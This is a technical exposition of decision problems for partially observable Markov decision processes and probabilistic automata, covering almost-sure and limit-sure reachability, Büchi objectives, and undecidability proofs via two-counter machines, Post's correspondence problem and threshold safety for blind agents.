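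Positive reachability, by contrast, is easy to decide. If the graph of states has a path to a goal state, an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random will follow that path with positive probability, whatever it observes. If there is no path, no policy can succeed. The problem is NLOGSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as finding a path in a directed graph and can be solved in polynomial time.

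### Reaching a goal with probability one

An almost-sure reach-avoid objective requires the agent to reach a goal state with probability one and a bad state with probability zero. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, note that some runs may still never reach the goal, just as a coin tossed until it lands heads could land tails every time.

Suppose a lock takes either a red key or a blue key, with probability ½ each. The right key turns only half the time, and the wrong key never turns. After a failed attempt with the red key, either key could still be the right one, so the support has not changed. An agent that always plays the same action in the same support therefore uses one key forever and opens the lock with probability ½. Alternating between the keys opens the lock with probability one, because the probability that the lock is still closed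 after n attempts with each key is 2⁻ⁿ.

One fixed action per support is enough for safety but may not be for reachability, because different states in the support may need different actions and the agent can't tell which state it is in. In general, the agent can choose at random among all the allowed actions, so that it tries each of them again and again. This policy needs to remember only the current support. A deterministic policy can cycle through the actions instead, but it needs some extra memory.

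We assume that goal states, like bad states, are absorbing. An action is allowed if it cannot take the agent to a support from which success is no longer certain. The algorithm has to find these supports and actions together.

1. Run the safety algorithm on the supports, and allow only those actions whose edges all lead to supports that remain.
2. For every remaining support and every state in it, check whether the process can get from that state to a goal while the agent plays only allowed actions. Delete the support if any of its states has no such path.
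3. If step 2 deleted anything, repeat step 1 on the supports that are left.

Step 2 searches a graph whose vertices are pairs of the true state and the agent's current support. There are at most n · 2ⁿ pairs, so the whole procedure takes exponential time.

If the agent starts in a remaining support and picks allowed actions at random, it never leaves the remaining supports. Every pair has a path to a goal, which the agent follows with at least a fixed positive probability. If it leaves the path, it reaches another such pair and can try again, so it eventually reaches a goal with probability one. Conversely, the algorithm never deletes a support from which some policy succeeds with probability one, because such a policy reaches only supports of the same kind, and each state in them must have a path to a goal.

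Step 2 has to check every state because it is not sufficient for the support graph, with a positive probability on each edge, to reach a goal support with probability one. Junges and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary but then treat it as equivalent to the original question. In the hidden chain, now with state 3 as the goal, the support graph reaches {3} from {1, 2} with probability one, but the process reaches state 3 with probability only 1/2. State 2 has no path to state 3, so the algorithm above correctly deletes {1, 2} and then {0}. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives another counterexample with a single action.

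In the tiger problem, the reach-avoid objective is to open the safe door. While both positions of the tiger are possible, listening is the only allowed action, and it never leads to the goal, so the algorithm deletes this support and the answer is no. Belly and colleagues change only what the agent hears when it listens. It gets an ordinary sound from the correct side with probability 0.80, one from the wrong side with probability 0.15, and an unmistakable sign of the tiger's position with probability 0.05. The answer is now yes, since the agent can listen until it gets the unmistakable sign and then open the safe door. The probability that it is still waiting after 90 attempts is about 1%.

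Almost-sure reachability is EXPTIME-complete, with or without states to avoid. Junges and colleagues tried two ways of computing the winning region in practice. The first represents the support graph symbolically and finds the whole region, but it generally failed to avoid the graph's exponential growth. The second works backwards from the goal, using a SAT solver to look for memoryless policies that lead into the part of the region already found. Every support it adds is winning, but it may miss some winning supports. It handled POMDPs with billions of supports.

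### Near-certainty that no policy turns into certainty

In the original tiger problem, an agent that wants to open the safe door can listen until it has heard the tiger k more times on one side than on the other. The probability that it then opens the tiger's door is 1 / (1 + (0.85/0.15)^k), which is 15% for k = 1, about 0.5% for k = 3 and about 3 in 100 million for k = 10. This probability approaches zero as k grows but never reaches it, so the value of this reach-avoid objective is 1, but no policy succeeds with probability one.

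An objective is limit-sure if, for every ε > 0, some policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. When the agent observes the state, limit-sure and almost-sure reachability are the same. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) shows that they differ under partial observation, using an example smaller than the tiger. A blind agent can wait or commit. Each wait moves the process from a first state to a second with positive probability, say ½, and the process then stays in the second state until the agent commits. Committing leads to the goal from the second state and to a dead end from the first. An agent that waits n times before committing succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

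The agent does not need to count. If it commits at each step with probability ε and otherwise waits, it succeeds with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is about 0.98 for ε = 0.01 and approaches 1 as ε approaches 0. At ε = 0, however, the agent never commits, so a sequence of improving policies can converge to a policy that succeeds with probability 0.

### Why the best safety probability is always attained

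For safety, the limit of such a sequence is never worse than the sequence itself. Consider plans for the first n steps only. Randomising does not help, so we need only consider deterministic plans, and there are finitely many of these because there are finitely many actions and observations. One of them is therefore best. Let vₙ be its probability of staying safe for n steps. As n grows, vₙ never increases, so it converges to some number v. No policy can stay safe forever with probability above v, since its probability of staying safe for n steps would then exceed vₙ for some n.

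The last step is to find a single policy that achieves v. Arrange the plans in a tree. The nodes at depth n are the n-step plans that stay safe with probability at least v, and the parent of a plan is the same plan without its last step. Removing a step cannot make a plan less safe, so every parent also belongs in the tree. Since vₙ is at least v, the tree has nodes at every depth. Each node has finitely many children, so the tree has an infinite branch by König's lemma. This branch is a policy for the whole infinite run, and for every n it stays safe for n steps with probability at least v. The probability of staying safe forever is the limit of these probabilities, so it is also at least v.

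Some policy therefore attains the safety value. This makes the non-strict threshold problem unambiguous for safety, because the value is at least λ exactly when some policy stays safe with probability at least λ. It also makes limit-sure and almost-sure safety coincide, as Chatterjee and colleagues note in their survey.

If no policy is safe with probability one from a known starting state, then every policy fails within N steps with probability at least η^N, where N is again the number of supports. The safety value is then at most 1 − η^N. This gap below 1 can be very small, since with ten states and η = ½, N could be 1,023, which makes η^N about 10⁻³⁰⁸. But an algorithm can ignore the size of the gap and compute the winning region instead.

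The same argument does not work for reachability. In the tiger problem, the policy that waits for a lead of k listens longer before acting as k grows, so the infinite branch is the policy that listens forever. That policy is perfectly safe but never opens a door. The limit preserves safety because a policy that is safe at every finite step is safe forever. It may not preserve reaching a goal, because the step at which the plans reach the goal can grow without bound.

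### No algorithm recognises near-certain reachability

Gimbert and Oualhadj (2010) settled an open question by proving that limit-sure reachability is undecidable, even for blind agents. They state the result for probabilistic automata, which are finite automata that change state at random as they read a word and accept it with some probability. A blind agent's sequence of actions corresponds to a word read by such an automaton. Limit-sure reachability then becomes the value 1 problem, which asks whether there are words that the automaton accepts with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

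*Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) gives a short version of the proof. It starts from another undecidable problem, whether some word has an acceptance probability above ½. The proof turns any automaton A into a blind process that amplifies a small advantage over ½ into near-certainty.

The new process has a start state, a left copy of A and a right copy of A. From the start state, an action called "check" sends the process to each copy with probability ½. The agent then enters a word w followed by an end marker, and does this n times. Each time, the process returns to the start state if it is in the left copy and A rejects w, or if it is in the right copy and A accepts w. Otherwise it stays where it is. Entering words has no effect in the start state. After the n repetitions, the agent plays "check" again, which leads to the goal from the left copy, leads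 to a dead end from the right copy, and begins a new round from the start state.

Suppose A accepts w with probability x. At the end of the round, the process is still in the left copy with probability ½ · xⁿ and still in the right copy with probability ½ · (1 − x)ⁿ. Usually it is in neither, and the agent plays another round without knowing what happened. Over many rounds, the probability of losing is ((1 − x)/x)ⁿ times the probability of winning. If x = 0.6 and n = 10, this factor is about 0.017, so an agent that plays enough rounds reaches the goal with probability about 98.3%. With n = 20, this rises to 99.97%. If A accepts some word with probability above ½, the agent can therefore make the probability of reaching the goal as close to 1 as it likes by choosing a large enough n and playing enough rounds.

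If no word has x above ½, then at every check the process is at least as likely to be in the right copy as in the left, so no sequence of actions reaches the goal with probability above ½. The value of the new process is 1 if some word has x above ½ and at most ½ otherwise, so an algorithm that could recognise value 1 would solve the undecidable question about A. The proof also shows that no algorithm can separate automata of value 1 from those of value at most ½, even if it may behave arbitrarily on automata with values in between.

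*Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj, 2011) proves that the value 1 problem remains undecidable when the automaton has only one probabilistic transition. The problem is also harder than the strict threshold problem, where finding one policy that exceeds the threshold proves that the answer is yes. For value 1, finding a policy that succeeds with probability 0.999 doesn't establish that other policies get arbitrarily close to 1. *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* (Fijalkow, 2014) reviews results on the problem's exact complexity, which imply that neither the yes-instances nor the no-instances are semi-decidable.

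### Objectives that continue forever

The last two objectives in the standard comparison are Büchi and coBüchi. A Büchi objective requires the run to visit a goal state infinitely often. A coBüchi objective requires the run to visit bad states only finitely often, so it is safe from some point on. Bad states need not be absorbing here. The 2009 paper and the survey by Chatterjee and colleagues together give the following complexities for POMDPs.

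| Objective | Positive probability | Probability one | Arbitrarily close to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | NLOGSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Büchi | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| coBüchi | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |

Two of the new entries follow from methods already described. For almost-sure Büchi, the agent uses the reachability algorithm without making the goal absorbing. It chooses at random among the actions that keep it in supports where every state has an allowed path to a goal, so it reaches a goal infinitely often. For positive coBüchi, the agent needs a path to a state from which it could stay safe with probability one if it knew it was there. The test for positive safety is the same, except that there the path must avoid bad states.

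Positive Büchi is undecidable because it contains the limit-sure problem. Suppose the tiger problem restarts, with the tiger placed at random, whenever the agent opens the safe door, and the tiger's door is still fatal. The Büchi objective is to open infinitely many safe doors. An agent that always waits for the same lead has the same risk in every round and eventually opens the wrong door. But it can wait for a lead of 1 in the first round, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on. Its risk then falls from 15% to 3% to 0.5% and keeps falling, and the probability that it never makes a mistake is about 0.82. No finite-state controller can do this, because the agent has to remember which round it is in. Any finite-state controller that keeps opening doors has a positive minimum risk per round.

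The same construction works for any reachability problem that restarts visibly after each success. If the value of one round is 1, the agent can keep the sum of the failure risks over all rounds small, so it succeeds forever with positive probability. If the value is c < 1, the probability of k successes in a row is at most c^k, which tends to zero. An algorithm for positive Büchi would therefore decide limit-sure reachability. For automata, Fijalkow's 2014 review describes a simple reduction from the value 1 problem to the positive Büchi problem, and a more complicated one in the opposite direction that makes the automaton exponentially larger.

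Almost-sure coBüchi is undecidable even for blind agents. In their survey, Chatterjee and colleagues trace the proof to the approximation problem for probabilistic automata, which is to distinguish automata that accept some word with probability at least 1 − ε from those that accept every word with probability at most ε. If the agent observes the state, every problem in the table can be solved in polynomial time.

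## Probabilistic automata and why reachability thresholds are undecidable

The proof that no algorithm can recognise near-certain reachability reduces from another undecidable problem, whether a probabilistic automaton accepts some word with probability above ½. That problem and the threshold problems for POMDPs are undecidable because chance allows an automaton with finitely many states to check a computation of any length, which no ordinary finite automaton can do.

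### Acceptance probability as a matrix product

A probabilistic automaton has a finite set of states, some of which are accepting, and a finite alphabet. Each letter a has a square matrix M(a), whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that the automaton moves from s to s′ when it reads a. Every row adds up to one. The row vector π gives the probability of starting in each state, and the column vector f has a 1 for every accepting state and a 0 for every other state. The probability that the automaton accepts the word a₁a₂…aₘ is then

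π · M(a₁) · M(a₂) · … · M(aₘ) · f.

Fijalkow gives an example with three states, a simplified version of one from the paper in which Michael Rabin introduced these automata in 1963. Call the states *undecided*, *accept* and *reject*. The automaton starts in *undecided* and reads a word of 0s and 1s. Each letter leaves it undecided with probability ½. Otherwise a 1 moves it to *accept* and a 0 moves it to *reject*, and it stays there. With the states in this order, the matrices are

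M(0) = [½ 0 ½ ; 0 1 0 ; 0 0 1] and M(1) = [½ ½ 0 ; 0 1 0 ; 0 0 1].

The starting vector is (1, 0, 0). For the word 01, multiplying this vector by M(0) gives (½, 0, ½), and multiplying the result by M(1) gives (¼, ¼, ½). The middle entry belongs to the accepting state, so the acceptance probability is ¼, which is 0.01 in binary. Every word's acceptance probability is likewise the binary fraction formed by its letters. For example, the automaton accepts 10 with probability ½ and 11 with probability ¾. The automaton has only three states, but the probability distribution over them can encode a number with as many binary digits as the word has letters.

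The emptiness problem is to decide, given an automaton and a number λ called the cut-point, whether the set of words accepted with probability above λ is empty. In the three-state example, the set is nonempty for every λ below 1, because the automaton accepts a word of n ones with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. Finding such a word is semi-decidable, because an algorithm can try words one after another until it reaches one accepted with probability above λ.

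Undecidability does not depend on which cut-point strictly between 0 and 1 is chosen. For example, a cut-point of ½ becomes 0.9 if the automaton accepts every word outright with probability 0.8 and otherwise runs as before. A word originally accepted with probability x is now accepted with probability 0.8 + 0.2x, which is above 0.9 exactly when x is above ½.

In 1969, Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda published the first proof that emptiness is undecidable. Azaria Paz reproduced it in a 1971 monograph, and most later papers credit Paz, although the monograph credits Nasu and Honda, as Rote (2024) notes in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched a different proof in 1989. Lipton (2009) recalls in *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness* that it began with a question from Condon. She asked whether multiplying a probability vector by either of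 two stochastic matrices, in any order and any number of times, can push its first coordinate above 2/3 or always leaves it below 1/3. The proof shows that no algorithm can decide this. It is the more useful of the two proofs for POMDPs because it also rules out approximation.

### A computation written as a word

Condon and Lipton started from two-counter machines. Such a machine has finitely many control states and two counters that hold nonnegative integers. At each step, based on its control state and which counters are zero, it changes each counter by at most one and enters a new control state.

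Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that two-counter machines can compute anything a Turing machine can. One counter can hold several numbers as the exponents of different primes. For example, 72 = 2³ · 3² stores 3 and 2. The other counter provides working space for multiplying and dividing. No algorithm can therefore tell whether a given two-counter machine, started with both counters at zero, ever halts.

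A word can list every step of a run. Suppose a machine starts in control state p, moves to q while raising the left counter to 1, moves to r while raising the counters to 2 and 1, and then lowers the left counter to 1 and halts in h. Write each value of the left counter as a block of a's and each value of the right counter as a block of b's, always with one letter more than the value so that no block is empty. The run becomes

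ab p aab q aaabb r aabb h.

An ordinary finite automaton can check that the blocks and control states in this word alternate correctly, that the run starts in p with both counters at zero, that every change of control state follows the machine's rules, and that the last control state is the halting one. It cannot check that the counters change correctly, because it would have to compare the lengths of neighbouring blocks, which may be arbitrarily long, and this would take unlimited memory.

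### Comparing two lengths with coins

A test based on an idea that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1981 compares the lengths with four fair coins. Let the blocks have lengths i and j. The automaton flips

- a red coin twice for each letter of the first block,
- an orange coin twice for each letter of the second block,
- a blue coin and a green coin once each for every letter of either block.

It does not count the flips. For each coin, it remembers only whether the coin has ever landed tails. Let A be the event that the red coin or the orange coin lands heads every time, and let B be the event that the blue coin or the green coin does. The red coin has 2i flips and the orange coin 2j, while the blue and green coins have i + j flips each, so

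Pr(A) = 4⁻ⁱ + 4⁻ʲ − 4⁻⁽ⁱ⁺ʲ⁾

Pr(B) = 2 · 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺ʲ⁾ − 4⁻⁽ⁱ⁺ʲ⁾.

In each line, the last term corrects for counting twice the case in which both coins land heads every time. This term cancels when we subtract, which leaves

Pr(A) − Pr(B) = 4⁻ⁱ − 2 · 2⁻ⁱ · 2⁻ʲ + 4⁻ʲ = (2⁻ⁱ − 2⁻ʲ)².

The difference is zero if i = j and positive otherwise. For lengths 2 and 2, both probabilities are 1/16 + 1/16 − 1/256 = 31/256. For lengths 2 and 3, Pr(A) = 1/16 + 1/64 − 1/1024 = 79/1024 and Pr(B) = 2/32 − 1/1024 = 63/1024. The difference is 16/1024 = 1/64 = (¼ − ⅛)².

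So far the test separates these cases only weakly, since 79/1024 is only about 1.25 times 63/1024. To widen the ratio, the automaton also tracks i − j modulo 12, which takes twelve memory states. If the result is nonzero, the lengths differ; if it is zero, they are either equal or at least 12 apart. If they are at least 12 apart and i is the smaller, then Pr(A) is at least 4⁻ⁱ and Pr(B) is at most 2 · 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺ʲ⁾, so A is at least 2^(j−i−1) ≥ 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as likely as B.

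The comparison returns "different" if the lengths differ modulo 12, or if A happens and B does not. It returns "same" if the lengths agree modulo 12 and B happens without A. Otherwise it returns nothing. Excluding the cases where A and B both happen subtracts the same amount from both probabilities, so equal probabilities stay equal and the ratio between unequal ones grows. "Same" and "different" are therefore equally likely when the lengths are equal, and "different" is at least 2,048 times as likely when they are not.

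Freivalds's own version was a simpler race, with one flip for each letter, in which a block wins if all of its flips land heads. Shorter blocks win more often. Freivalds used it for automata that can move back and forth over the word and so can repeat the race on the same two blocks. An automaton that reads the word only once needs a word that contains many copies of the blocks, and the lengths may differ from copy to copy. If half of the copies have lengths 2 and 14 and the other half have lengths 14 and 2, the two blocks win equally often, as they would if the lengths were always equal. Lipton explains that this is why the new test had to be symmetric. The probabilities of events A and B don't change when i and j are swapped, so copies with swapped lengths don't cancel each other out.

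### Checking a whole run, many times over

A run of m steps requires 2m comparisons, one for each counter at each step. When a counter should rise or fall by one, the automaton skips one letter of the longer block. Each comparison uses its own coin flips and involves only neighbouring blocks. As Rote points out, the automaton therefore never has more than three comparisons under way at once, so finitely many states suffice.

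At the end of the run, the automaton gives the verdict "correct" if every comparison returned "same", "incorrect" if every comparison returned "different", and no verdict otherwise. If the run is genuine, both verdicts are equally likely, because the two results are equally likely in every comparison. If any counter changes wrongly, at least one comparison is at least 2,048 times as likely to return "different" as "same", and no comparison is more likely to return "same". The verdict "incorrect" is then at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct".

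A verdict is extremely rare because it requires many coins to all land heads, so the word has to repeat the run many times. The automaton accepts as soon as it reaches a "correct" verdict, but rejects if it reaches ten "incorrect" verdicts first. It also rejects if the word ends before either happens or fails one of the ordinary checks.

If the machine halts, there is a word that repeats its genuine halting run t times. Each verdict is equally likely to be "correct" or "incorrect", so the probability of ten "incorrect" verdicts before the first "correct" one is 2⁻¹⁰, less than 0.001. The probability that the word ends too early approaches zero as t grows. For large enough t, the automaton accepts this word with probability above 0.99.

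Suppose the machine never halts. Any word that passes the ordinary checks then consists of purported halting runs, each with a mistake in some counter. Even if the runs all differ, each verdict is "incorrect" with probability at least 2048/2049. The probability of ten "incorrect" verdicts in a row is at least (2048/2049)¹⁰, about 0.995, so the automaton accepts every word with probability below 0.01.

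If an algorithm could tell automata that accept some word with probability above 0.99 from those that accept every word with probability below 0.01, it could be used to solve the halting problem. The emptiness problem is therefore undecidable for every cut-point between 0.01 and 0.99. This holds whether the probability must exceed the cut-point or only reach it, because the highest acceptance probability in these automata is either above 0.99 or at most 0.01.

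The gap between the acceptance probabilities of genuine and false words can be made arbitrarily close to 1. If the automaton waits for 20 "incorrect" verdicts instead of ten and counts modulo 40 instead of 12, it accepts a long enough genuine word with probability close to 1 − 2⁻²⁰, so it rejects such a word about once in a million runs. It accepts any false word with probability at most about 4 in 100 billion.

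The gap is between the acceptance probabilities of different automata's best words, and a single automaton may still accept other words with probabilities inside it. If the machine halts, some words repeat its run slightly too few times, and their acceptance probabilities may be near ½. Rabin's 1963 paper implies that such probabilities cannot be avoided in general, because if no word's probability falls within some interval around the cut-point, an ordinary finite automaton can recognise the same set of words.

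The size of the automaton depends on the machine but not on how long the machine runs. A longer run lengthens only the word, which becomes enormous. Rote estimates that a run of m steps needs roughly 5 · 4^(m²) copies, which is about 10⁶¹ for ten steps. The check is impractical, but the proof requires only that a suitable word exists.

The proof that probability-one safety is EXPTIME-hard uses a hidden tape cell, which can check only machines with limited memory. The coin test can compare counters of any size, so it can check machines with unlimited memory, but it has a small chance of rejecting a genuine run or accepting a false one. Both errors are acceptable under a threshold, but neither is acceptable under a probability-one requirement.

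### The older proof and its tiny margins

Nasu and Honda's proof and several later simplifications start from Post's correspondence problem. An instance is a list of pairs of strings, and the question is whether some sequence of these pairs, with repeats allowed, gives the same string when the first strings are joined in order as when the second strings are. For example, the pairs (1, 101), (10, 00) and (011, 11) have the solution 1, 3, 2, 3, since 1·011·10·011 and 101·11·00·11 are both 101110011. No algorithm can decide for every instance whether a solution exists.

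The three-state automaton that reads binary fractions turns this into a question about probabilities. Each letter stands for a pair. With probability ½, the automaton processes the first string of each pair and accepts with probability v, the binary fraction that these strings spell. Otherwise, it processes the second strings and accepts with probability 1 − w, where w is their binary fraction. It therefore accepts the word with probability x = ½ + ½(v − w), which equals ½ exactly when v = w. In the example, the sequence 1, 3 spells 1011 and 10111, so v = 0.6875, w = 0.71875 and x ≈ 0.484.

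Different strings can represent the same fraction. For example, the sequence 1, 3, 2 produces 101110 and 1011100, which have the same value because a final zero adds nothing. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) uses a version of Post's problem in which every string begins with 1. This removes the ambiguity if the automaton treats the first digit as the least significant.

A product automaton reduces "equal to ½" to "at least ¼". It runs two independent copies of the original automaton on the same word and accepts if the first copy accepts and the second rejects. If the original accepts with probability x, the product accepts with probability x(1 − x) = ¼ − (x − ½)², which reaches ¼ only if x = ½. Emptiness is therefore undecidable for "at least ¼". For a strict inequality, another automaton runs this product with probability ½ and otherwise accepts with a positive probability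 smaller than any nonzero shortfall from ¼ that the product could have on a word of that length. Its acceptance probability exceeds ⅛ exactly when the word solves Post's problem. The lecture notes state the undecidability of all three questions, "equal to ½", "at least ¼" and "above ⅛".

This proof is shorter than Condon and Lipton's, but its margins are tiny. If two strings first differ at about the hundredth digit, x can differ from ½ by as little as about 2⁻¹⁰¹, and the product from ¼ by about 2⁻²⁰². On its own, the proof leaves open whether an algorithm could decide emptiness for automata whose best word is not so close to the cut-point. Gimbert and Oualhadj's amplification, which turns a small advantage over ½ into near-certainty, shows that no algorithm can. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) generalises the amplification from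 ½ to any cut-point, converting an automaton with d states into one with 2d + 3 states. If the original accepts no word with probability above the cut-point, the new automaton accepts every word with probability at most a small bound chosen in advance.

### From words to policies

A blind agent's policy is a fixed sequence of actions, so it can represent a word. We can turn a probabilistic automaton into a blind POMDP by keeping its states and probabilities and making each letter an action. We then add a "stop" action that leads from every accepting state to an absorbing goal state and from every other state to an absorbing dead end. An agent that plays the letters of a word and then stops reaches the goal with exactly the word's acceptance probability, while an agent that never stops never reaches the goal.

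Randomising doesn't help the agent, because a randomised policy only averages over fixed sequences. Some policy therefore reaches the goal with probability above λ exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above λ. An algorithm for the reachability threshold problem would solve the emptiness problem, which is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists. Blind POMDPs are a special case of POMDPs, so the problem is undecidable for POMDPs in general.

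The "stop" action prevents the agent from succeeding by passing through an accepting state midway through a word. Condon and Lipton's automaton does not need this action because it never leaves its accepting state.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) brought this result into planning in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*. They proved that no algorithm can decide whether a probabilistic planning problem has a plan whose chance of success exceeds a given threshold. They also proved that the corresponding questions are undecidable for POMDPs without a time limit, where the objective is discounted or undiscounted total reward, average reward per step, or avoiding certain states. Avoiding certain states is a safety objective and needs a separate argument. Rote notes that Madani, Hanks and Condon's 2003 journal article also contains a detailed version of the Condon–Lipton proof, which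 the 1989 paper had only sketched.

The 1999 results extend to approximation. Suppose an algorithm could estimate the reachability value of any POMDP, meaning the highest probability of reaching the goal, with an error of at most 0.4. In a POMDP built from a two-counter machine, the value is above 0.99 if the machine halts and below 0.01 if it doesn't. The estimate would be above 0.59 in the first case and below 0.41 in the second, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem. The same argument works for any guaranteed error below ½, provided that the gap between the two values is wide enough. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a smaller error than always answering ½, which is never wrong by more than ½.

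An algorithm can still approach the reachability value from below by trying longer and longer plans and recording the best success probability so far. This record converges to the value, but the user never knows how close it is. If a machine halts after ten steps, the record may still be close to zero after the search has tried every plan with a billion copies of the run, because roughly 10⁶¹ copies are necessary. The search would look much the same at that point for a machine that never halts. The algorithm lacks a method that always produces upper bounds converging to the value. With such bounds, it could stop once the upper and lower bounds were close enough.

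A time limit makes the problem decidable, since there are only finitely many plans for a given number of steps. Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, lets an algorithm approximate the best reward as closely as one likes by planning far enough ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, for example, everything after the first 100 steps adds at most 0.9¹⁰⁰/0.1, or about 0.0003. But the algorithm still cannot always tell whether the best reward exceeds a threshold, because the reward may lie closer to the threshold than any precision tried so far. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the current results for expected reward. The threshold problem is decidable for a finite number of steps, but undecidable for total reward and for average reward per step when there is no time limit. For discounted reward, the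 strict version is semi-decidable but undecidable. Reachability without a time limit can be expressed as total reward by giving a reward of 1 for entering the goal and nothing otherwise.

The same reduction applies whenever one sequence of actions has to serve many possible states. *Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tsai, Phalakarn et al., 2025) considers an examiner who repeatedly gives a set of problems to a population of candidates. Each set moves known fractions of the candidates to each grade. Even an examiner who knows everyone's grade has to choose the same problems for all of them. The paper proves that it is undecidable whether the distribution of grades can reach a target set with probability above a given threshold.

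### How small an undecidable automaton can be

The Condon–Lipton automaton needs a very large number of states because it has to incorporate the rules of the two-counter machine. Proofs based on Post's correspondence problem show that emptiness is undecidable even for small automata. Volker Claus showed in 1981 that nine states are enough, and Rote reduced this to seven in the second of the two 2024 papers.

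The construction writes the two strings as decimal fractions v and w and tests whether (v − w)² is zero. Expanding the square gives v² − 2vw + w². The automaton can update these terms as it appends digits to the strings if it tracks six quantities: v, w, v², w², vw and the constant 1. Each pair of strings has a 6 × 6 matrix, and multiplying the matrices corresponds to joining the strings. The matrices do not yet contain probabilities, so to turn them into a probabilistic automaton, Rote adds a seventh state and then mixes each matrix with completely random movement, which gets 99% of the weight.

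The random movement reduces the automaton's information about the strings by a factor of 100 per letter, so the acceptance probability of a word with m letters differs from 1/7 by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 100⁻ᵐ. The probability is above 1/7 if the word solves Post's correspondence problem and below 1/7 otherwise.

Some of these results hold for a fixed alphabet and fixed matrices, with the starting distribution as the only input. Their proofs use a version of Post's problem in which only one string of one pair varies. Every solution begins with that pair and uses it again only when repeating the whole solution. The reduction can therefore multiply the matrix for this pair into the starting distribution beforehand, and the matrices for the other pairs do not change.

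| States | Letters | What the input can vary | Cut-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | matrices and starting distribution | 1/7 |
| 7 | 6 | starting distribution only | 1/7 |
| 18 | 2 | matrices and starting distribution | 1/18 |
| 28 | 2 | starting distribution only | 1/28 |
| 6 | 4 | matrices and output values | any |
| 6 | 5 | output values only | any |

Each row of the table describes a set of automata for which Rote proves that emptiness is undecidable, whether the cut-point must be exceeded or only reached. In the last two rows, the states have output values between 0 and 1 instead of simply accepting or rejecting. A state's output value is the probability of accepting a word that ends in that state. Rote's first 2024 paper had used 11 states and 53 letters for a fixed automaton with a varying starting distribution.

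In the other direction, Claus showed that emptiness is decidable for automata with two states. With ordinary accepting and rejecting states, the problem remains open for three to six states. Six seems to be the limit for the present method, since the quadratic test tracks six quantities. Rote expects that a proof for five states would need a completely different idea.

Adding a "stop" action, a goal and a dead end to the automaton in the second row turns it into a fixed blind POMDP with nine states and seven actions. Only the agent's initial belief changes from one instance to the next. No algorithm can decide for every initial belief whether the agent can reach the goal with probability above 1/7. Analysing the model in advance, for however long, therefore does not make the problem decidable.

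But this POMDP is easy to approximate. Whatever the initial belief, the random movement brings the acceptance probability close to 1/7 within a few letters, so an algorithm needs to compare only short words. The value is never less than 1/7, and for the initial beliefs that Rote's proof constructs, the formulas imply that it is at most a millionth above 1/7. For these beliefs, the undecidable question therefore concerns only differences within that millionth. To rule out approximation as well, one can apply the amplification to the six-state automaton in the fifth row, which gives an automaton with 2 · 6 + 3 = 15 states and six letters. Its best acceptance probability is either arbitrarily close to 1 or below an arbitrarily small bound, and no algorithm can tell which. However, its matrices are no longer fixed, because the amplification builds the starting distribution and the output values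 into the transitions.

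## Why safety thresholds are undecidable as well

The proof that reachability thresholds are undecidable does not carry over directly to safety. In that proof, a blind agent spells out a word for a probabilistic automaton and then plays "stop", which leads to the goal or to a dead end. If we make the dead end a bad state and ask about safety instead, the agent can avoid it by spelling forever. The agent is then safe with probability one whatever the automaton accepts, so the answer to every threshold question is yes.

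Planning problems avoid this difficulty because only goal states carry a reward, so a plan that never reaches one earns nothing (*Decision-Theoretic Planning*, 2011). Papers that call every threshold question about POMDPs undecidable often rely on the planning result or on results about automata that read finite words. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013), for example, traces the claim to automata on finite words. The claim is also true for safety, but its proof needs something that forces the agent to finish.

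A fixed deadline would force the run to end, but this would also make the problem decidable. In their 2009 paper on monitors, Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan instead let the run end at random.

### A run that can end at any step

As before, we can treat a monitor as a blind POMDP in which the alarm is the bad state. For a threshold x chosen by the designer, the monitor permits a stream of events if it raises the alarm on that stream with probability below x. The monitor then permits at least one stream exactly when a blind agent can stay safe with probability above 1 − x.

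Chadha and colleagues start from an undecidable problem, whether a given probabilistic automaton accepts some word with probability above ½. They add two sinks to the automaton, one safe and one bad. Whenever the agent plays a letter, the process moves to each sink with probability ⅓, and with the remaining probability ⅓ the automaton reads the letter as usual. If the agent plays "stop", the process moves to the safe sink from an accepting state and to the bad sink from any other state.

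An agent that spells forever ends up in the safe sink with probability ⅓ + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = ½ and in the bad sink with the same probability, so this strategy is no longer perfectly safe.

Now suppose the agent plays a word u with |u| letters, which the automaton accepts with probability ρ, and then stops. The run is still going when the agent stops with probability 3^(−|u|). If it has already ended, it is equally likely to have ended in either sink. The probability of staying safe is therefore

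½ · (1 − 3^(−|u|)) + 3^(−|u|) · ρ = ½ + 3^(−|u|) · (ρ − ½).

This exceeds ½ exactly when ρ does. For a two-letter word with ρ = 0.6, each sink has received 4/9 of the probability before the agent stops, leaving 1/9. Stopping sends 0.6 of that remainder to the safe sink, for a total of 4/9 + 0.6/9 ≈ 0.511. With ρ = 0.4, the total would be about 0.489, and the agent would do better by never stopping.

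Some policy is therefore safe with probability above ½ exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above ½, and no algorithm can decide for every process whether such a policy exists.

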